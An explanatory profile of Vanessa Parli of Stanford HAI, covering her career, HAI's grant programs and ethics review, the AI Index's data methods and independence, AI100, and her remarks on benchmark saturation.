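# Vanessa Parli: research programs at Stanford HAI and the AI Index

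## Who is Vanessa Parli, and how did her role at Stanford HAI change?

Vanessa Parli is Managing Director of Programs and External Engagement at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds research on artificial intelligence, teaches about it, and advises governments and companies. She manages the AI Index, an annual report of data on the state of AI, as well as HAI's research partnerships with industry, executive education, and work with policymakers. She previously directed the institute's research programs. She trained as an industrial engineer and came to Stanford from management consulting.

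People who follow AI progress are most likely to know her work through the AI Index. She also sits on its steering committee. Reporters and officials use the Index for figures on what AI systems can do, what they cost and which countries are regulating them. Canadian parliamentarians, for example, consulted the Index team about facial recognition and then used its data in a report on how to regulate the technology, according to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023).

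### The institute and its reports

Stanford launched HAI in March 2019 under two directors, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and philosopher John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost. They planned to have humanists and social scientists work on AI alongside engineers. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) divides the institute's research into three areas: the effects of AI on people and society, AI that extends what people can do, and AI that draws on human intelligence. HAI gives grants to professors in all seven of Stanford's schools, so some of the money goes to law, medicine and education as well as computer science. By its fifth anniversary, it had funded projects by more than 400 faculty members, according to James Landay, a computer scientist and HAI co-founder, in The Stanford Daily's *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (2024).

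HAI publishes the AI Index each spring. A steering committee directs it, and its team gathers data from universities, companies and nonprofits and collects some of its own. The 2021 edition, the fourth, covered hiring, corporate investment, regulation, technical advances, diversity in the workforce and ethics, according to Stanford HAI's *2020–2021 Annual Report*. Two years later the team estimated the cost of training individual AI models (about $2.1 million for Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind) and expanded its tracking of AI legislation from 25 countries to 127.

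HAI administers AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, and a standing committee of AI leaders from several institutions manages it. About every five years, much less often than the Index comes out, a panel of experts writes a report on the state of the field and its effects on society. These reports rely mostly on the experts' judgment, unlike the Index, which is mostly numbers.

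Many of the Index's numbers on technical performance come from benchmarks, which are standard tests in which researchers give every AI system the same questions or tasks and compare the scores. In its annual review of the 2024–25 academic year, for example, Stanford HAI reported that one of its research centers had run 48 vision-language models, which handle images as well as text, on 35 sets of test data that year. The same center's main testing project, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, scores systems on fairness, efficiency, robustness and how much toxic text they produce, as well as on accuracy.

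### Engineering and consulting

Parli has a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering from Arizona State University and a master's in engineering management and computational mathematics from Johns Hopkins University. Industrial engineering is about improving an organization's processes, and engineering management is about running technical teams and projects, so both are closer to administration than most degrees held at an AI institute.

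She then worked as a management consultant. In her entry on the Stanford University Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) page, she writes that she advised nonprofits, biotech companies and government agencies, drawing on data science, statistics and machine learning, and that she aimed to make complex methods accessible to decision-makers. She doesn't name her employer or clients or give dates.

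She also lists no doctorate or research papers. She has used machine learning in practice, but she describes a career of running programs and explaining technical work to people outside the field, which also fairly describes her work at HAI.

### The research post

In 2019 Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist working with HAI's leaders, posted an advertisement for a Director of Research Programs to a mailing list. This was the institute's top research job, and Parli's name does not appear in its annual reports until later. HAI may well have hired her by another route, but the advertisement is still the best guide to what the institute wanted from the post.

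The director would report to HAI's co-directors and answer for the whole research program. Much of the work was turning the co-directors' and faculty's goals into calls for proposals, events and groups of researchers from different schools. HAI expected the research budget to start at several million dollars a year and grow, with cloud computing credits and fellowships on top. The director would also supervise the staff of AI100 and the AI Index. HAI had combined these responsibilities from the beginning, which explains why Parli was in charge of research grants and also had a hand in reports on the state of the field.

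The institute ideally wanted "an established AI researcher" or someone with deep knowledge of the subject. Parli's background better fits the managerial side of the job description.

Parli was on the staff of Stanford HAI by 2020–21, the institute's second academic year. HAI's report for that year lists her as Interim Director of Research. The report covers a white paper from October 2021, so HAI finished it after the academic year had ended, and she may have taken the title that autumn rather than when she joined.

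A year later the institute listed her as Associate Director of Research Programs. The change probably marked the end of an interim arrangement rather than a demotion. In the same report, Stanford HAI announced that Landay had become vice director and faculty director of research, and Parli was the only person on the senior staff list with a research title. Landay, a professor, seems to have taken the top research role, with Parli as the senior administrator under him, though HAI does not say this explicitly.

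The work included both grants and events. During 2021–22 the research team held 19 weekly online seminars, which more than 3,300 people from 90 countries attended. It also ran a three-hour workshop where about 40 Stanford professors looked for collaborators in other fields, and another workshop with ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, on the data used to train AI systems. HAI credits all of this to the team and does not say which parts Parli did.

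Parli's role had grown by the next report. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2023*, which covers the 2022–23 academic year, has a long section on research and education that opens by naming her, now Director of Research, as the person who led the work. The section also covers the grants, AI100 and the AI Index. Education, which had its own director on the two earlier staff lists, included student groups, graduate fellowships, programs for schools and courses for executives from companies such as Barclays and Accenture. HAI gives no date for the promotion, but she was probably promoted in 2023, since the 2022 report came out early that year and the next one mentions events from that November.

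HAI also added a layer of management above her. In the 2019 advertisement, the research director reported directly to the co-directors. By 2022–23 Russell Wald, who had built up HAI's policy work, was deputy director and oversaw research, education, communications, industry programs and policy.

She kept the director's title for at least another year. In its report for 2023–24, Stanford HAI called her its Research Director and said that she and Ge Wang, a Stanford professor of music and computer science, hosted *OffScript*, a video series in which they interviewed guests about AI and other subjects. Stanford HAI's *Staff* page still listed her as Director of Research in early 2025.

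Parli did not make the decisions to fund particular projects alone, and may not have made them at all. In a biography from her time as director, Stanford HAI wrote that she "leads the HAI grant programs". But it used nearly the same words about Landay in its annual reports, and reported that in 2020–21 he led the two main grant competitions from the call for proposals to the final decisions. Other professors led smaller programs. Both descriptions can be true if the faculty chose the projects and Parli's staff ran the competitions. Many universities divide the work this way.

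### From research to external engagement

Parli's current title, Managing Director of Programs and External Engagement, first appears in Stanford HAI's report for the 2024–25 academic year, which quotes her on the AI Index. The report includes download figures for the Index up to September 2025, so it was released that autumn at the earliest. She took the new post some time between the staff list of early 2025 and the report's release.

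HAI was reorganizing at about the same time. It had just absorbed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the university's oldest AI research group, and planned to merge with Stanford Data Science the following year. Stanford HAI's *About* page now describes a shared vision of "AI and data science". The *People of HAI* page lists Landay as the sole director, a role previously shared by three co-directors. Wald is executive director and Li is founding director.

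In the older of her two official biographies, HAI said she led its grant programs, research workshops and conferences, student groups, and the "state of AI" reports, AI100 and the AI Index. Her team also studied how well these programs brought together researchers from different fields. In the current biography, she lists industry research partnerships, executive education, policy engagement and the AI Index, which is the only item in both. As research director she mostly served Stanford professors and students, whereas she now works largely with companies, executives and officials.

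A short biography can leave things out, so the omission of grants and AI100 does not prove that she no longer works on them. There is also little independent evidence to check it against. Sektor 3.0's *Vanessa Parli*, a speaker page for a Polish conference, lists the same duties, but its wording is almost identical to her Stanford profile and evidently comes from it.

In the 2019 hiring round, Reich's message advertised four senior posts, for research, education, policy and corporate engagement. Parli began in research, and her current duties extend to the other three areas. Executive education was the smallest change, since HAI already counted it as part of her section in 2022–23. Industry and policy were newer to her role. Panos Madamopoulos-Moraris had headed the industry programs since at least 2020–21 and still did in early 2025, when Elena Cryst was director of policy and society. Parli's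 biography does not show whether each area still has its own head working under her.

The areas she took on were large by then. In 2024–25, HAI's industry program paid for more than 50 new research projects, and 475 executives and other leaders from over 70 companies attended the institute's executive courses. HAI also ran courses with Accenture in Abu Dhabi and Singapore. It brought 25 congressional staff members to its annual AI training and held a one-day version for 44 California state government staff. Parli was still Director of Research for at least the first months of that year, so these figures describe the work she took over more than her own management of it.

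## What did the research programs she led fund, and did they work?

While Parli ran HAI's research programs, they funded hundreds of mostly small, early-stage projects led by Stanford professors. Some produced strong results. The programs' overall success is harder to judge because HAI reports what the winning teams achieved but not what happened to the teams it turned down.

Stanford HAI had given $50 million to more than 400 faculty members by July 2025, according to its *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* (2025). By late 2026 the total was over $60 million for 600 projects, according to its *Grants* page.

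### What HAI pays for

Seed grants are small awards that help a team get first results on a speculative idea. HAI announced 31 of these projects in January 2024 in *35 Stanford Research Teams Receive 2023 HAI Seed Grants* (Stanford HAI, 2024). A year later, Stanford HAI (2025) announced that 32 teams would share $2.37 million, or about $74,000 each. One team planned to develop better drought warnings for cities, and another planned to test how AI-writing detectors handle essays by neurodivergent students. HAI also gave some teams an extra $10,000 to bring their findings to policymakers.

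The largest awards are the Hoffman-Yee grants, which philanthropists Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee fund. A winning team gets up to $500,000 in the first year and can compete for up to $2 million more over the next two years. Six teams shared $2.75 million in 2022 (Stanford HAI, 2022), and six more shared $3 million in 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2024). In November 2026, after Parli had moved to her current post, seven teams won $3.5 million in total, according to Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants* page.

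HAI also gives researchers up to $100,000 in credits for Google's cloud computers. One team used them to develop a new way of training language models. The resulting models outperformed GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the work won a best paper award at a leading machine learning conference in 2024. HAI also covers a year of basic expenses for "affinity groups", in which students from different fields study an AI topic together. It supported 12 of them in 2024–25.

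In its 2025 financial year, Stanford HAI spent $3 million on Hoffman-Yee grants, $2.3 million on seed grants and about $370,000 on cloud credits. These three programs made up less than half of the $12.8 million it gave Stanford researchers that year.

### How a team gets a grant

The rules differ by program, but Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* call describes the process in the most detail. A Stanford faculty member had to lead each team. Professors could join at most two proposals and lead only one.

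Projects also had to fit HAI's research themes, which were then the three areas in its 2024 annual report. A seed project needed to fit only one theme, while HAI encouraged Hoffman-Yee teams to cover at least two. These themes were so broad that they probably ruled out few AI projects. HAI has since adopted new ones: speeding up discovery, transforming education, and shaping AI for the good of society.

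Hoffman-Yee applicants first had to submit a two-page letter explaining, in plain language, the problem, what was new about the team's approach, who would benefit and what could go wrong. A review committee read the letters and invited some teams to submit full proposals three months later. It judged them on collaboration between fields, on training for future leaders in AI, and on boldness, especially compared with the research that other funders usually support.

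For the 2024 competition, a committee of Stanford professors and AI experts chose the six winners from 39 interested teams. Professors also reviewed the 2022 proposals in two rounds. This is consistent with Parli's office running the competitions and faculty picking the projects.

Winners can spend the money on salaries, tuition, supplies, small equipment and travel, but not on consultants or contractors. HAI takes 8% as an infrastructure charge. After six months the team presents its work to HAI's directors, and at the end of the year it competes for follow-on funding with a progress report, a public talk and a private interview. Most teams that compete succeed. According to Stanford HAI, four teams won follow-on funding in the round before the 2024 competition, and five of the six 2024 winners later got up to $2 million each, bringing the program's total to $27.6 million.

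The first round is much harder to win, particularly for seed grants. In the competition that ended in April 2026, 29 of 272 applicant teams won, about one in nine, according to Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026).

### The Ethics and Society Review

HAI doesn't release the money until a team has been through the Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel of professors asks how the research could harm society. American universities also have institutional review boards, but these protect study participants. Under federal rules, the boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A team that builds software from existing data may therefore need no ethics approval, even if a government could use the software for surveillance.

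The review started in 2020, and *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Applicants write a short statement about the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will reduce those risks. HAI chooses the proposals it would like to fund, and then at least two professors from different fields read each one, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel either clears the project or asks the team to respond. As a last resort, it can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

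One large project, for example, planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. It also worried that software rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those who were easiest to engage and neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups of students, and consult experts on educational equity.

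That year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked all six large teams and ten seed teams to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, panelists raised a risk the researchers had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the 35 lead researchers on the seed projects, and 23 responded. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those whose projects the panel had cleared without further questions would do so only if required.

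In follow-up interviews with researchers from 15 projects, four people named something specific they had changed. One of them was thinking of reorganizing a study of smart buildings around privacy. Six others said it was too early to name a change but expected the review to shape their work.

The survey is good evidence that the review makes researchers consider risks they had missed, but weaker evidence that it changes the research much. It can't show that the review prevents harm. It relied on researchers' own opinions and had no comparison group, and the people who created the review also published the evaluation. They acknowledge that they didn't know how applicants thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied because they liked the idea of the review.

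Parli seems to have had a limited part in the paper. Its acknowledgments thank her for her support, but she is not an author.

### From proposal to result: social media feeds

Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist and a co-chair of the ethics review, led one of the teams that won a Hoffman-Yee grant in 2022. Social media companies mostly rank posts by how likely each user is to engage with them, which can favor divisive posts. His team proposed to build broader social goals into the ranking, such as less hostility between political groups. The team included experts in computer science, communication, psychology and law.

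*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) describes the online experiments the researchers started with, which involved 1,380 people in one study and 558 in another. The researchers moved anti-democratic posts to the bottom of a feed, added warnings to them or removed them, and compared these feeds with ones sorted by engagement or by time.

They then ran a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US election campaign (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). Volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers counted a post as polarizing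 if it expressed at least four of them.

The extension pushed these posts far down the feed for some volunteers and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds. The experiment lasted ten days, with no changes for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party before and after the experiment, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarizing posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group afterward, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, and the first effect could be as small as 0.15 points. But feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as the researchers had predicted, so chance is a less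 likely explanation.

People who saw fewer polarizing posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X, which matters because a company is more likely to adopt a new ranking system that doesn't drive users away. The experiment can't show whether the effects last longer than a week or extend to people who see little political content, whom the researchers screened out.

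Bernstein told Stanford HAI that the grant let his team "hit the ground running" and produce the results that launched the effort. This is a clear success for a program that funds ambitious ideas before there is much evidence for them. But HAI chose this example to promote the program, so it may not be typical.

### The "multiplier effect"

In January 2025, Parli said that HAI had awarded about $14 million in seed grants since its founding, and that the funded teams had raised another $25 million elsewhere. That is about $1.80 in outside money for every dollar HAI awarded. She said this "multiplier effect" showed that the program could identify promising early research.

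One success was Coteach.ai, a tool that adapts middle-school math lessons to individual students. Dora Demszky, a Stanford education professor, and colleagues developed it with a seed grant and a second HAI grant. It won a competition with 1,900 entries and received $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, more than five times the average seed grant.

The teams might have raised much of the $25 million without HAI's grants. Stanford professors are good at winning grants, and HAI funds only a small share of applicants, so its winners probably have better ideas or stronger records than most. HAI also didn't explain how it decided which outside money to count.

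A second problem is that winning a grant can itself help a researcher win more. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants to a Dutch program for early-career scientists who scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups were almost equally good, so any large later difference probably came from the grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners raised more than twice as much as the narrow losers. Winners had more resources for new applications, as *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* explains, while many losers stopped competing.

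If HAI's grants work the same way, its teams could have raised a lot of outside money even if HAI had picked them at random from its better applicants. That would be a good argument for giving seed grants, but it wouldn't show that HAI is good at identifying promising research, which is what Parli said the figures validated.

Other studies differ on how long this advantage lasts and how much it helps the research. British early-career medical researchers who won grants later raised more money, according to *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*. Their academic output was no better overall than that of unsuccessful applicants, although women who won gained more citations. In the United States, *Early-career setback and future career impact* reports that scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) received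 $290,000 less from the agency over the next five years, but the gap then closed. All three studies covered competitions quite different from HAI's, in which a university institute gives small sums to its own professors, so although they show that the problem is real, they don't show how large it is at Stanford.

The ratio still shows that other funders were willing to put substantial money behind researchers HAI had backed early, so at least some of the projects led to larger projects. If the grants were responsible for just 56% of the $25 million, they brought in as much as they cost. HAI could better estimate the grants' effect by checking how much the teams it narrowly rejected went on to raise.

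### Federal research cuts

In July 2025 Parli argued that HAI's grants had become "more important than ever" because many researchers were losing the money they needed to test new ideas. Stanford HAI blamed the losses on cuts at the NIH and the National Science Foundation, two major funders of American research.

For individual Stanford researchers, she was probably right. Judith Fan, a psychologist, said HAI had helped with a workshop just as future NSF support was becoming uncertain. HAI was also in a better position than many research groups because gifts and other income made up about 84% of its revenue in the 2025 financial year, while sponsored research made up only 4%.

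But HAI is far too small to make up for large federal cuts. It didn't say how much the agencies had cut, but the NIH alone has a budget of more than $40 billion a year, so even a 1% cut would exceed $400 million. That is more than 30 times what HAI gave researchers in 2025, and over 11 times its total spending of $34.5 million. Stanford's own losses would be a fairer comparison, since HAI funds only Stanford teams, but HAI gave no figure for those either.

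The seed program's total funding fell from $2.37 million in the round announced in January 2025 to $2.17 million in April 2026, even though Landay said HAI had received a record number of compelling proposals. That demand supports Parli's argument, though much of it may come from general excitement about AI.

The cuts could also reduce how much further funding the seed grants bring in, the multiplier she had praised six months earlier. Researchers often use early results to apply for larger grants, and federal agencies are among the main places they apply.

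## What is her part in the AI Index and AI100?

Parli has been on the AI Index steering committee since the 2023 edition, and HAI lists her as an author of the reports. She now manages the Index as part of her job, but other people edit it and lead the research. Her connection with AI100 is weaker. As research director she had some administrative responsibility for the project, but a separate panel of experts wrote its latest report.

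### Joining the committee

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), published that March, does not list Parli among the committee members, authors or people thanked for their help. By April 2023 she was on the committee and tenth of 14 authors on the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023). She therefore joined the committee between those dates, around the time she rose from associate director to director of research.

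Her tenth place means little, because HAI listed most of the committee alphabetically. The next year, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) listed her fourth, ahead of the alphabetical part of the list. Stanford HAI's *Industry, Innovation* page still called her a committee member when the 2025 edition came out. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) listed her fifth of 23 authors.

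In the 2026 AI Index, HAI thanks people by chapter for "data, analysis, advice, and expert commentary". Parli is one of only five people credited in the introduction and all nine chapters, along with the editor, the research manager and the committee's two chairs. Most other committee members are credited only on chapters where they have expertise. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor of bioengineering and medicine, is credited only on the medicine chapter.

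Parli probably reads or helps coordinate the whole report, which would fit her job. But HAI doesn't separate writing from advice in these credits, so they don't show that she wrote any of it.

According to Stanford HAI's page on Loredana Fattorini, Parli and six others also wrote a paper on the methods behind a related project, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. This website compares AI activity in 36 countries.

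### How HAI makes an edition

Sha Sajadieh, the current lead editor, manages the report's "direction and development" alongside the committee, according to Stanford HAI's *Sha Sajadieh* page. Daniel Zhang was editor in chief in 2022, followed by Nestor Maslej in 2023 and 2024. Maslej stayed on as an affiliated researcher after Sajadieh took over.

The AI Index team is small for a report of more than 400 pages. In 2026, Stanford HAI listed its members as Sajadieh, research manager Loredana Fattorini, three affiliated researchers and two students. They write the drafts themselves and use ChatGPT and Claude to help with copy editing.

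Outside organizations supply much of the data. Quid, an analytics company, provides investment figures, while LinkedIn and Lightcast provide data on jobs and skills. GitHub, which hosts software projects, counts those involving AI. The consulting firm McKinsey surveys companies about their use of AI. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, worked with HAI on the 2026 science chapter.

The team does some of its own analysis as well. To count AI research papers, it takes records from OpenAlex, a database of more than 260 million publications, and runs their titles and abstracts through software that sorts them by topic. It also estimated the carbon emissions from training 52 AI models, based on the type of chip, how many hours it ran and where the computers were.

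### From a database to a chart

The number of "notable" AI models from each country is one of the Index's most quoted figures. The Index bases it on a database of important models kept by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch picks the models by hand, usually because they advanced the state of the art, had historical significance or attracted many citations.

The Index team copies the database on a particular day. The team assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it belongs to an institution there. It then publishes a chart of the number of models from each country, citing Epoch as the source.

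A model with authors in two countries can count for both. The counts for the eight places on the 2025 chart add up to 107 models, but the same chapter's breakdown by type of developer includes only 102.

When HAI released the 2026 AI Index on April 13, it credited the United States with 50 models, China with 30 and South Korea with five. The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026) reported that South Korea's science ministry publicized the country's third place. But the ministry thought HAI had left some models out and asked it to check again, according to Digital Today (2026).

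On April 23 the ministry announced that South Korea's count would rise to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). HAI's revised report, which uses an April 22 copy of Epoch's database, lists 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean.

HAI corrected the figures quickly, and the ranking of the top three stayed the same. But South Korea's count rose by 60% in ten days, so small differences between countries with only a few models mean very little. The ministry also had an interest in the result, since five of the eight models came from a project the government was promoting. The models may all have deserved a place, but a country is more likely to get a full count if its officials check the list.

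Stanford HAI reported that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion for China. Quid builds these totals from commercial databases of companies and deals, searching for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". HAI warns that the totals probably understate China's spending because they leave out government guidance funds, through which the state invests in industries it wants to develop. It cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

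HAI is open about that problem, but its description of the method isn't entirely consistent. A company must have raised more than $1.5 million to be included in the data, counting funding since 2013 according to the chapter but since 2015 according to the appendix.

### Presenting the findings

Parli's clearest individual contribution is explaining the Index to people outside HAI. In April 2025 she and Russell Wald, HAI's executive director, presented that year's findings to startup founders and investors at a venture capital firm in Manhattan. In *What AI startup founders thought about Stanford's 'wake-up call' report*, Konrad (2025) quotes Wald as saying that people outside the field were most surprised by how fast China was catching up.

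That July she moderated a panel at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), as Lee (2025) describes in *USC ISI and Stanford HAI Host 2025 AI Index Panel*. USC ISI's *AI Index* (2025) page for the event also billed her as the keynote speaker on the 2025 findings. She asked the panelists about AI in science, the weaknesses of current systems, fears of job losses and different countries' strategies. The published answers came from the panelists, including the Index's two chairs, Ray Perrault and Yolanda Gil, so they aren't evidence of Parli's own views.

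Parli also manages the Index in her current post, though HAI doesn't explain how this differs from Sajadieh's role. Most likely Sajadieh runs the report day to day, while Parli is responsible for the Index as one of several HAI programs.

Stanford HAI reported that by September 2025 people had downloaded that year's AI Index report 114,497 times and viewed its web pages 467,851 times, and that viewership had grown about 34% over the previous edition. News organizations ran 440 stories about the report in its first week. Committee members also held dozens of briefings requested by policymakers, journalists and large technology companies.

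These figures measure attention better than use. A download doesn't show that anyone read the report, and many news stories probably repeated the same few findings. The requests for briefings are better evidence that people wanted to use the data, though HAI doesn't give an exact number. Parli called the Index "a compass for policymakers, researchers, and the public" in HAI's annual report.

### Changes to the committee in 2026

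In January 2026 Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new committee members:

- Russ Altman of Stanford
- Carla Brodley, a computer scientist at Northeastern University
- Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden
- Vipin Kumar, a data scientist at the University of Minnesota
- Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a former chief AI adviser at the US government's standards agency
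- Dan Weld of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit

Parli was one of ten members who stayed on the committee when Katrina Ligett and John Etchemendy left. The committee, co-chaired by Gil and Perrault, had 18 people when the 2026 report came out.

The membership had changed again by November. Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* page now lists Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as an emeritus member. Clark had been a member since the Index started in 2017 and was its co-chair from 2019 to 2024. Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce's research division and an adjunct professor at Stanford, appears as co-chair with Gil, although the page also gives his title as "Chair-Elect". Perrault is no longer on the list.

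### Is the Index independent?

Some of the people who direct the Index have worked for companies it covers, though HAI calls it an independent initiative and promises "unbiased, rigorously vetted, and broadly sourced data". In April 2026, five of the 18 committee members had a company among their listed employers. Clark was at Anthropic, James Manyika at Google, Juan Carlos Niebles at Salesforce and Yoav Shoham at AI21 Labs, all of which develop AI. The fifth, Terah Lyons, worked for the bank JPMorgan Chase.

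The conflict can involve the main findings. While Clark was on the committee, HAI published the 2026 edition, which had as one of its headline results that Anthropic's best model led its top Chinese rival by 2.7%. That doesn't mean Clark influenced the comparison. In the same edition, HAI criticized Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for no longer disclosing basic facts about their most powerful models, such as size and training time. A committee that only protected its members' employers would probably have left that criticism out.

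Stanford also has a stake in the results, because it is tied with Tsinghua University in Beijing for the largest number of notable models produced by any university over the past decade.

Some data suppliers also have commercial interests. Microsoft, a major AI developer, owns LinkedIn and GitHub. McKinsey, whose survey supplies the Index's data on how companies use AI, sells advice on adopting it. That survey had 1,993 respondents, 38% of them from organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion, so it may represent large companies better than typical ones.

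HAI has good answers to these concerns. Most committee members work outside industry, and all six who joined in January came from universities and nonprofit research organizations. HAI publishes the raw data behind its charts, names its sources and describes many of its methods in an appendix, so readers can check individual numbers. The South Korean correction shows that HAI will fix errors.

Open data is less helpful for judging the committee's choices about what to measure and which results to emphasize. A reader can check a chart, but can't easily tell whether the committee considered and dropped another. HAI lists members' employers at the front of the 2026 report, but gives no rules there about when members must stay out of a decision. Publishing such rules would be an easy way to make the claim of independence more convincing.

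Parli's own job raises a similar question because she manages both HAI's research partnerships with companies and a report that compares companies' products. HAI's industry programs brought in $22 million for research and collaborations in 2024–25, according to Stanford HAI, so the institute has a financial reason to stay on good terms with businesses. There is no sign that this has changed the Index's findings. Still, it would be safer to give the editor final say over the findings and keep the people who manage company partnerships out of those decisions.

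### AI100

The AI Index began within AI100, and some of the same people still work on both. Parli's older biography says she led both, which probably overstates her role in AI100. AI100 published its second report in 2021 and its third in November 2026, so it published none while she was Director of Research, from about 2023 to 2025. She may have helped prepare the third.

The standing committee commissioned the new report, and Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, led the study panel, according to Stanford HAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the 12 panelists included Peter Norvig, Sara Hooker and Toby Walsh, who is also on the Index committee. Parli did not chair the panel, and its findings shouldn't be attributed to her.

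The panel concluded that building models with ever more data and computing power, the main method behind recent progress, was reaching its limits because high-quality data was running short and the computing cost too much. It also wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its economic benefits had not appeared in national statistics or company returns.

Seven months earlier, HAI had listed accelerating AI capabilities as the first takeaway of the 2026 Index. The two positions are compatible, since the panel expected further progress from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason, but their emphases are quite different. The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time people read it.

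## What has she said about AI progress and how to measure it?

Parli's main public argument, which she made in April 2023, is that many standard AI tests have become too easy and leave out things people care about, such as bias. AI has improved very quickly since then, so it would have been wrong to conclude from her remarks that progress was running out. Her point about what the tests leave out has held up well. She has said much less about where AI is heading.

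### The 2023 interview

In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview published the same day as that year's AI Index, Parli said the Index team had checked about 50 benchmarks in areas such as vision and language, comparing the best result so far on each with the best result a year earlier. Records had often risen a lot in previous years, but most barely moved in 2022, so the team left some benchmarks out of the report.

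One example was ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images for software to classify. The best system got 91% right in 2021, and the record rose by only 0.1 percentage points the next year. Another was the Visual Question Answering Challenge, which has open-ended questions about images. The best model scored 84.3%, compared with about 80% for people. Parli said most benchmarks had reached 80–90% accuracy, a point where "we cannot do much better".

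She also argued that a high score doesn't mean a tool behaves the way people want. ChatGPT, then about four months old, scored well on some benchmarks but still gave wrong answers and said things its users didn't want. Other tools made sexist images. Developers work toward benchmarks, so she wanted new ones that reflected how people hope to use AI. A test that covered both accuracy and toxicity, for example, could show whether improving one made the other worse. She added that numbers can't capture everything that matters.

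As an example of a better test, she gave the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), and she mentioned that it is HAI's own. HELM gives each model many kinds of tasks and scores more than accuracy. Its robustness score, for instance, shows roughly how well a model handles small changes to a question. A company choosing a customer service chatbot might pick the second most accurate model if HELM showed that the most accurate one was also the rudest.

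### How many tests are saturated?

Parli judged benchmarks by how much the best score rose in a year. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, instead call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone can expect. A benchmark can still separate models that all score above humans, so passing the human score isn't enough. By this standard, the visual question answering result was weaker evidence of saturation than the ImageNet one.

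The researchers studied 60 text-only benchmarks. For each, they compared the gap between the first- and fifth-placed models with the gap that chance alone might produce:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index S runs from 0 to 1, and a benchmark counts as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, which happens when the gap between the scores is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

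Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. This seems to confirm what Parli said, but the total depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They treated each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results.

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and the top and fifth-ranked models score 90% and 88%. Treating it as a 100-question test gives a standard error of 4.4 points and an index of about 0.82, which is high. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.44 points and the index is almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the real number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order from least to most saturated was similar. The study is therefore much better evidence of which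 benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't show whether models are near a test's ceiling, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. A test on which five models are stuck at 30% would count as highly saturated. The researchers call this stagnation and point out that such a test can become useful again when better models arrive.

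Parli's method has the opposite weakness. If every leading model gains ten points in a year, her method shows fast progress, but the test may not distinguish those models any better than before.

The two most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of questions, with older and smaller tests more saturated. The age trend was modest and not statistically significant by itself. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to reduce saturation, but this finding is weak because only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

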